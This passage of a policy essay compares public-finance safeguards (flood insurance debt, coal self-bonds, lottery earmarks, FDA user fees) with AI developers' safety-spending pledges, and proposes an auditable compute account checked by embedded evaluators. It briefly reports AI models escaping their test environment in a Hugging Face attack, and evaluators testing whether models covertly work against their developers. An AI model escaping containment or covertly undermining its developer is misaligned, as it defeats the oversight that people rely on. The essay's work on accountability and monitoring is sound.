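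Cancelling the debt meant that the Treasury would never get back the $16 billion it had lent. Because premiums hadn't covered the programme's costs as they were supposed to, that cost shifted to taxpayers.

FEMA has since introduced a pricing system, Risk Rating 2.0, which GAO explains is meant to match each premium more closely to the individual property's flood risk. FEMA is also phasing out the grandfathered rates. These changes should reduce both problems for future policies. But they can't do much about the existing debt, because a premium that only covers a house's expected claims leaves nothing to repay money borrowed for earlier floods. If FEMA charged more, today's homeowners would be subsidising people who were insured 20 years ago.

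There is a reasonable case for some subsidy. Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, which represents private insurers, has said that the programme underprices its cover. He also said that its flood maps and its work on building codes and floodplain management are things "the private sector could never replace", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program*. These benefits reach people who have no flood policy, so GAO's principle suggests that taxes should pay for part of them. Congress could do this openly by voting for a fixed sum each year. When the subsidy comes through low premiums instead, its size is unknown until after a disaster.

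### A promise backed only by the promiser: coal companies' self-bonds

US coal companies have to restore land after mining it, for example by regrading and replanting it. Much of this expense comes when a mine is earning little or nothing, so the law requires a guarantee in advance. A company can buy a surety bond, in which another firm guarantees the cost, or put up an asset such as a certificate of deposit. In some cases it has been able to offer a "self-bond", a guarantee based on its own finances. Regulators held about $10.2 billion in guarantees of all three types in 2017, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018).

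Self-bonds are attractive because the company doesn't have to pay a guarantor or tie up its assets. But they are reliable only while the company is financially healthy, when the public is least likely to need them. A fall in demand for coal closes mines, which leaves more land to restore, and at the same time drains money from the companies that promised to restore it.

Three of the largest US coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. They had $2.3 billion of self-bonds between them, according to *Now is the time to end self bonding*, a report by WORC, which campaigns against the practice. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* gives a similar figure of $2.4 billion for bankrupt coal companies, more than 60% of the $3.86 billion of self-bonds nationwide.

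The $2.3 billion was the amount at risk, not necessarily the amount lost. All three companies reorganised instead of closing, and a reorganised company can continue restoring its land or replace its self-bonds with stronger guarantees. Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, considered it a critical question whether they could afford to do so. There doesn't seem to be a reliable public total for what states recovered against the self-bonds, so we can't conclude from the bankruptcies either that taxpayers lost $2.3 billion or that the guarantees worked.

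The danger would have been greatest if a company had closed for good. Suppose it had self-bonds of $500 million and the state, competing with other creditors, recovered only $100 million. The public would then have to pay the remaining $400 million or leave the land damaged. With a sound surety bond, the guarantor would owe the money instead.

In May 2016 Joe Pizarchik, the head of the federal office that oversees mine restoration, advised states not to accept new self-bonds, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016). Two years later GAO recommended ending the practice, as Environmental Protection's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018) reported. WORC acknowledges that the companies still using self-bonds had good credit ratings when it wrote its report. Those ratings offer some reassurance, but they describe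 the companies' finances at the time, and the land may not need restoring for decades.

### Fungibility: lottery money for schools

Many US states reserve lottery profits for education, but this money is fungible too. If a state already spends $10 billion on schools, legislators can give them $500 million in lottery profits, as the law requires, and cut other school funding by the same amount, leaving the schools no better off.

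Standard economic theory predicts roughly this result. *Does Earmarking Matter?*, a paper from a Stanford research institute, explains that states usually spend far more on education than their lotteries provide, so a rule about lottery money does little to restrict how legislators divide the total. Yet the paper found that a dollar of lottery profit reserved for education raised current education spending by about 36 cents more than a dollar that wasn't.

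Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, reached a broadly similar conclusion. At the time, 38 states had lotteries, and 16 of them reserved the profits for primary and secondary schools. The researchers tracked the same states over several years to see how school spending changed with lottery profits. Each dollar reserved for schools raised school spending by 50 to 70 cents. In the example above, schools would gain $250 million to $350 million, and legislators could use the rest elsewhere.

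The two results measure different things and are compatible. The 36 cents is how much more a reserved dollar of lottery profit adds to education spending than an unreserved one, while the 50 to 70 cents is the total a reserved dollar adds. Both would be true if an unreserved dollar added 14 to 34 cents.

These estimates are useful but may overstate how much lotteries help schools, because states choose whether to reserve lottery money for education. A state whose voters have become keener on education might reserve the money and also raise school budgets for reasons unrelated to the lottery. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* notes that some scholars think states with these rules invest less in education over the long run, because lottery money lets lawmakers move general funds to other purposes.

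Some of the intended beneficiaries can lose even when total spending rises. *Supplement or Supplant?*, a study of higher education by Bell, Wehde and Stucky, found that lottery money came with slightly higher state funding and a large increase in merit-based scholarships, but a fall in need-based ones.

Official reports on lottery spending don't show whether the money paid for anything new either. California requires schools to report how they spend theirs, and in 2024–25 they used 49.4% of it for salaries and benefits, according to the California Department of Education's *Lottery K-12 Expenditures for 2024-25*. That is a proper use, but schools have to pay their teachers with or without a lottery. To tell whether the lottery money added to school spending, we would need to compare the whole school budget before and after the money arrived.

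### A safeguard that partly works: drug-review fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Its reviews used to take so long that in 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The FDA would use the money to hire more staff and finish reviews sooner, so that patients could get new drugs and companies could start earning from them earlier.

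The risk was that Congress would treat the fees like lottery money and cut the FDA's ordinary funding by the same amount. Companies would then have paid for faster reviews without getting them. GAO's guide reports that something similar sometimes seemed to happen at agencies that relied on fees.

Congress therefore attached three conditions to the drug fees, which the FDA describes in its annual reports. The agency's ordinary appropriation, excluding fees and rent, must be at least as large as in 1997, after an adjustment. Congress must also approve the fee amount in each year's budget. Finally, the FDA must spend at least as much ordinary public money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, again after an adjustment. Economists and officials call this last kind of rule a maintenance-of-effort requirement.

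The spending condition is effective because the penalty is much larger than the saving. If an agency had to spend at least $200 million of public money to collect $1.2 billion in fees, spending only $190 million would save it $10 million but lose it the right to the fees. A statutory request that Congress not replace public money with fees would have been much easier to ignore.

The FDA met all three conditions in the 2023 fiscal year. It reported collecting $1.223 billion in drug fees and spending $1.251 billion, covering the difference with money left over from earlier years. Fees and public money together supported the equivalent of 4,807 full-time staff.

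The safeguard sets only a minimum amount of public funding, so the public's share of the cost can shrink as fees grow. It also doesn't account for what Congress would have given the agency without the fees. If Congress would otherwise have doubled the public budget for drug reviews, it could keep that budget at the 1997 level and still satisfy the law, even though much of the fee money would be replacing the increase.

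The minimum can also take money from other FDA work. FDA officials told GAO that it had left less for reviewing generic and over-the-counter medicines and for inspecting factories. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reports that the House of Representatives' draft budget for the 2026 fiscal year raised the same problem. Agency sources feared that the FDA would have to cut other work to reach the required spending on reviews. The rule has therefore protected public money for drug reviews, but partly by shifting shortfalls to activities that have no minimum of their own.

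Critics also object that fees make the regulator dependent on the companies it regulates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017), the FDA and industry representatives have to agree on the performance goals that the fees will support. Congress then renews the arrangement for five years at a time. An agency that needs over a billion dollars a year in fees has a reason to keep the industry's support for the next renewal. O'Leary (2013) also connects the fees with questions about the agency's priorities and how much control Congress has over it.

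This worry is plausible, though it is easier to describe the incentive than to show that it has changed the FDA's decisions. A company pays for a review, not an approval, and can't take its application to a friendlier American regulator if it dislikes the answer. The fees are more likely to influence which goals the agency concentrates on. If the agreed goals are mostly about speed, managers will focus on speed, and other duties may suffer even if nobody asks for a favour. ACUS (2023), a study for the federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, considered the danger that fees could distort agencies' decisions serious enough to make recommendations about it.

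### Possible counterparts at AI developers

Nuclear power companies had to pay the waste fee, and their contracts let them sue when the government did not meet its obligations. AI developers' promises to their own staff are voluntary and usually lack that legal force. The public programmes mostly went wrong after somebody had collected the money or set the price, whereas a voluntary promise can fail before anyone pays. These cases are therefore more useful as examples of what can still go wrong when a developer, or a government that taxes developers, does pay than as evidence of how often developers will break their promises.

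The FDA's rule is the easiest to adapt. A developer could agree to count new safety money towards a pledge only in years when its existing safety spending hadn't fallen. But that minimum would have to rise as the company grew, or it would soon be a small fraction of the total.

The last column of the table is inference about what each problem might look like at an AI developer, not evidence that any developer has done these things.

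| Pattern | Cause | Warning sign | Possible counterpart at an AI developer (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shifting | One party fails to deliver, and somebody else has to pay for the consequences | Money builds up while the work doesn't happen | A safety fund grows in value while donors and public bodies pay for the testing |
| Cross-subsidy | Prices don't reflect the different costs of different users | No separate figures for each group's costs | Customers of a low-risk product pay for safeguards that only a riskier product needs |
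| Underfunding | Income is below the long-run cost, but bad years are rare | Repeated rescues after years of apparent surpluses | A safety budget looks sufficient until a serious accident |
| Promise backed only by the promiser | No outside guarantor and no assets set aside | The promise is worth least when people need it most | A pledge of future cash has no reserve behind it, and revenue falls |
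| Fungibility | The reserved money is small compared with total spending | Reports cover the reserved money but not the whole budget | A company announces new safety grants and cuts its own safety teams |

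## Which kinds of monitoring show whether promised spending occurs

AI developers publish no accounts of their safety work comparable to the public accounts of the Nuclear Waste Fund, which show how much money the fund holds and how little of it the government has spent on waste. Outsiders have to piece together developers' safety spending from leaks, tax returns, share filings, lawsuits, scorecards and, since October 2026, evaluators who work inside the companies. These sources show fairly well whether a grant reached its recipient, but none has yet provided an independent figure for how much compute a developer uses for safety.

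### Leaks and departing staff

Current and former employees supplied most of the public evidence about OpenAI's 20% pledge. They know details that no official filing contains, such as how much compute a team requested and who refused the request. But most know only their own team's budget, and they tend to speak up when something has gone wrong. A reporter can't go back to them every quarter for the same figure, so leaks rarely show whether spending is rising or falling.

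Employers have a lot of influence over this source because they decide who sees internal information and who keeps a job. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time on it. Silicon did not make clear what they were accused of leaking, so there is little basis for connecting the dismissals with the team's shortage of chips. Altman later said that the company had dropped its silencing clauses for departing staff in May 2024, The Decoder reported. This change made speaking out easier only for people who had already left.

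Three more dismissals at OpenAI became public in October 2026. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had all worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He said the company told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing, according to the Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

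OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI's research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' open letter covered and said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi noted that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the three what this further breach was.

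Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, especially from an organisation that also works with its rivals, and a researcher could share too much with an evaluator while trying to help. None of the three is known to have accused OpenAI of withholding promised money or chips. Their dismissal matters here because it could discourage the next person who learns that a manager has rejected a safety team's request for compute from reporting it. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva. If he's right, OpenAI's staff will probably be more careful about discussing budgets as well as trade secrets, whatever the company intended.

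The law offers limited protection to employees who report missed commitments. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, protects employees who work on managing severe risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the act. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or METR. A missed compute pledge usually wouldn't breach the act, so the employee would have to argue that the shortage of chips had itself created a specific and substantial danger.

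### Tax returns and share filings

Charity tax returns are the best evidence about grants because they name recipients and amounts. Observer used public tax data to identify two of the OpenAI nonprofit's safety grants in 2024. Charities prepare their own returns, but tax authorities can penalise false ones, and recipients can say whether they received the money.

The main weakness of these returns is delay. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes reported the OpenAI Foundation's holdings as of the end of 2025, so a grant made in January 2025 could have taken almost two years to appear. If later returns take as long, the public won't see what the Foundation paid in 2026 towards its $1 billion promise until late 2027, or what it paid in the first three months of 2027 until late 2028. The Foundation could avoid this delay by publishing a list of payments every quarter.

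The Foundation's return also leaves out the company's spending on its own researchers and chips. Brian Mittendorf, the Ohio State accounting professor, cautioned that these forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission, WTOP News reported. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund may be even harder to track because the company will own it. The fund's legal form will determine whether it has to file a charity's return.

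Anthropic's share-sale prospectus disclosed its revenue and total computing costs. Investors can sue over a materially false statement, so these figures deserve more trust than the same figures in a blog post. But the prospectus gives no safety budget, and investors have little reason to ask for one, since a few hundred million dollars of safety compute is small beside contracts worth hundreds of billions. Still, a listed company has to report its results every quarter, which could help outsiders check the total from which a developer calculates its safety share.

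### The attorneys general

State attorneys general have stronger powers, because they oversee charities and can demand documents. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, according to *Update* (2026) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring. The group considers the most important concession to be a requirement that the new company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions about safety and security. This requirement doesn't set a minimum for spending, so directors could comply with it and still decide that a safety team needs fewer chips.

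California has since shown how hard it is to get information even with legal powers. Rob Bonta, its attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena later that month. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reports that his complaint describes their replies to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been open about the incidents and is working constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested his allegations.

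The lawsuit is about dangerous models that escaped their test environment, so the safety budget may never come up. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. If Bonta's lawyers argue that OpenAI advertised its commitment to safety while refusing to fund the work, they would have a reason to ask for the compute budgets. The public might still not see them, because a judge can seal commercial records and the parties can settle.

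OpenAI has made another promise that would be hard to check. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is "investing significantly more" resources to intervene faster when models misbehave. As quoted, the promise includes no amount, starting figure or deadline.

### The AI Safety Index

Scorecards grade many companies using public information about them. The most prominent is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing, governance and existential safety. The institute collected evidence until 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute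 averaged their grades.

| Developer | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores. They may have worse safety practices, or they may simply have given the experts less evidence. These explanations are hard to separate using the index, especially since taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators.

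The index doesn't measure spending. None of the 37 indicators is named for money, staff numbers or compute. "Technical AI Safety Research" and "Supporting External Safety Research" come closest, but a company could do well on both by publishing good papers and helping a few universities. A grade of C+ therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic spends 3% or 10% of its research compute on safety.

A survey could collect some of this information. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies how many researchers and engineers worked on each of their safety teams. One company replied that this was confidential, another reported one team with three full-time staff and a second team with one, and a third described several teams without giving their sizes. These replies help a little, but headcounts don't show how many chips the researchers can use.

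The index is more useful for noticing when companies rewrite their promises. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Outsiders can check for such changes by comparing two versions of a document.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. These are reasonable cautions about the grades but matter less for the finding about pause pledges.

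### Duties to publish procedures and duties to report spending

Governments have started to require more disclosure from AI developers, mostly about how they manage risk. A duty to publish procedures would make a company explain how it tests a model for dangerous abilities, but the company could comply fully while assigning too few people to the tests. A duty to report spending would make it disclose how many people and chips it gave the testers.

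The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule about resources. Developers can use the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. But the code sets no amount and doesn't require companies to publish what they allocate. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, could ask a company for the figures, but the company's answer would probably stay confidential.

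California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework must cover areas such as testing, cybersecurity and internal governance, but need not include a budget or a share of compute. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027.

A developer could make a spending promise legally binding by including it in the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, because the law requires companies to comply with their published frameworks. OpenAI's 20% commitment would have been much easier to enforce if it had been in such a framework. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation is small compared with the value of a fifth of a large developer's chips, but a court case could make the spending figures public. However, the requirement to comply also gives a cautious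 lawyer a good reason to keep numbers out of the framework.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. How much they reveal about spending will depend on what the auditors must examine. If auditors only compare a company's actions with its published procedures, they will have no reason to look at the budget unless the procedures mention one.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which sets no amount for safety spending, encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI has described this part as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor could find that a control works without learning how much the company spent on it.

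### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could learn much more than regulators who rely on documents, because they can ask follow-up questions and look at internal systems. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Developer | Evaluator | Work | Access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | METR |
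| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Still being developed in October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological risks in the August risk report | Narrow, and it needs approval to publish | Probably SecureBio |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Agreed models, periods and questions | Not stated |
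| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | That run and its monitoring records | METR |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, results and researchers for six weeks | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training | Internal models and systems | Not stated |

METR has the broadest access at Anthropic. Its staff have company hardware and office space but can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that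 Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report arguing that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

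OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people the company hasn't approved in advance.

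Access to conversations would be very important for checking a compute pledge, because the evidence might be a chat message refusing a request for compute. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves who joins the evaluators' teams. A company can have good security reasons for this, but it shouldn't be able to choose who checks its safety spending.

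Zvi notes that none of the four groups' assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company follows its own practices and commitments, and considers checking this the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Transluce plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which will include how test results affect decisions to release models. That would help show OpenAI's priorities, but not its spending.

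Anthropic plans to have its evaluators monitor compute allocation, but no independent check of the 6% figure seems to have appeared yet. METR's *Updates* lists its publications up to 5 November, and none of the titles concerns safety spending or shares of compute.

Payment affects how independent these checks are. METR, which refuses payment from developers, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to send its own people to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for Faculty's work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

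Tom's Guide also reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. This shows why somebody needs to check whether pledged money is additional to existing spending. Anthropic's safety compute alone cost an estimated $356 million in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the company would spend $1 billion in about 17 months without doing anything new. The pledge is a large commitment if the $1 billion is all extra, but if existing work counts, Anthropic would have to cut its safety spending sharply to miss the target.

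### A compute account that an outsider could check

A developer probably already keeps records that could largely show whether it gave safety research the compute it promised. Researchers usually run experiments by submitting jobs to a scheduler, the software that assigns chips. The scheduler's logs can record who submitted each job, how many chips it used and for how long. With a few additions, the developer could turn these logs into an account of safety compute that an outsider can check.

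Before the period begins, the company would have to write down its definition of safety work and the total against which safety's share will be measured. Suppose it chooses all research compute from January to March, measured in chip-hours. A company with 100,000 identical research chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the logs cover only 180 million, it has to explain the other 36 million, perhaps as repairs or idle time, because leaving jobs out of the total makes the safety share look larger. Safety work of 10.8 million chip-hours is 6% of 180 million but only 5% of 216 million.

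Researchers would tag every computing job as safety, capability, shared or neither when they submit it. The scheduler would refuse untagged jobs and keep a dated record of any later change. A researcher who tags a job in January doesn't yet know whether the company will be short of its spending target in March, and so is less tempted to choose the convenient label. AI agents now start many jobs, and those jobs could take their tags from a project that a person has approved.

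Next, an outsider would draw a random sample of jobs and classify them again without seeing the original tags. A job's chance of selection should be proportional to its size, or thousands of tiny tests would crowd out the few jobs that use most of the chips. Someone other than the reviewer could draw separate samples of jobs with and without the safety tag, so that enough of each are reviewed.

Here is how the arithmetic could work, with invented numbers. The company's tags put 6% of research compute in safety and 94% in everything else. The outsider checks 300 jobs from each group, agrees that 240 of the first 300 are safety work, and finds 3 safety jobs among the second 300. The corrected share is

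6% × 240/300 + 94% × 3/300 = 4.8% + 0.94% = 5.74%.

The 95% margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the second group, because each of its sampled jobs represents far more compute. To check only whether the company has exaggerated, the outsider can use the first group alone. The share the company correctly tagged as safety is 4.8%, with a margin of about 0.3 points.

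This wouldn't take many people. At 20 minutes a job, 600 jobs would take one person 200 hours, or five weeks. Apollo is giving OpenAI two person-years for a different assessment. A small sample would also be practical for people to classify themselves. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident".

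Finally, the company would publish the total for each tag, the outsider's corrections and any revisions to earlier figures. It should also publish how much compute safety teams requested and how much of it managers refused, so that readers can tell whether a low share is due to small needs or rejected requests.

### Whether the account would survive an uncooperative company

The obvious way for a company to cheat is to relabel a capability experiment as safety research in the notes that the outsider reads. To catch this, the outsider needs to see code and results and to question the people who ran the job, including people the company didn't select. METR's access at Anthropic looks close to sufficient, while Apollo's at OpenAI probably isn't.

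A company can also tag every job correctly but widen its definition of safety work, for example to include ordinary product testing. To check for this, the outsider could apply the new definition to a sample of jobs from before the promise. If safety's share was already 9% under that definition and is now 10%, it has risen by only one percentage point. This test doesn't prove that the promise caused the rise, but it would show if the company had met its target mostly by relabelling existing kinds of work.

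Dual-purpose work is harder to classify because honest people will disagree about it. Two reviewers could classify the same jobs separately and publish how often they disagree. If they differ on a fifth of the safety jobs, a rise from 6% to 7% may reflect only how jobs were labelled. Large training runs are especially difficult because one job can use a great deal of compute to make a model both better at coding and less likely to help with weapons. The company would need a rule for such runs in advance, and the simplest is to count the whole run as shared. A promise could then set a minimum for work tagged only as safety, so that shared work would not count towards it.

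Companies have good reason to keep their logs secret, since a rival could learn a lot about a forthcoming model from the size and timing of its training jobs. An outside reviewer could read the logs under a confidentiality agreement and publish only percentages, a few months late. Anthropic has already published a percentage for one week, which suggests that such figures are not too sensitive to disclose.

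The percentage of current compute used for safety wouldn't show whether a developer had kept a promise of a fixed amount, such as OpenAI's promise of 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. An evaluator could instead publish the fraction of the promised compute that OpenAI has delivered so far, without revealing the original total. OpenAI would have to show the evaluator how much compute it had secured by that month, its rule for what counts and its logs since then. The result would be less precise than an account of current use, because old jobs may lack useful tags and some of the people who ran them have left. It could still distinguish a company that has delivered a tenth of what it promised from one that has delivered nearly all of it.

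The account would still depend on complete logs. A company could run capability work on chips it leaves out of the logs, which would inflate safety's share. Comparing the logs with cloud bills and audited computing costs would make large omissions difficult to hide. Chip-hours also don't measure the quality of the research, and safety researchers' salaries would need a separate count.

### What can be checked now

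No developer has published an account like this. As of early December 2026, outsiders can check promises about grants and evaluators much better than promises about compute.

| Commitment or claim | Can outsiders check it now? | When better evidence could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of compute | No, apart from leaks about one team | Mid-2027, when the four years end, if OpenAI opens its records |
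| Anthropic's 6% safety share | No, the company labelled the work itself | When an embedded evaluator publishes a check |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 | Largely, from its tax return and recipients | Already available |
| OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion | Only the grants it has announced | Late 2027 for most payments and late 2028 for the rest, unless it publishes sooner |
| Anthropic's $1 billion over five years | No | When it publishes a definition and a starting figure |
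| Embedded evaluators | Yes for their identity and stated terms, less well for their real access | As they publish their reports, including what they couldn't examine |

Grant recipients are the easiest people to ask, because they can confirm a payment before it appears in a tax return. Journalists and legislators can ask a developer how much compute it owes, how much it has delivered and how much its safety teams requested but didn't get. METR's staff at Anthropic may already be well placed to check the company's answers.
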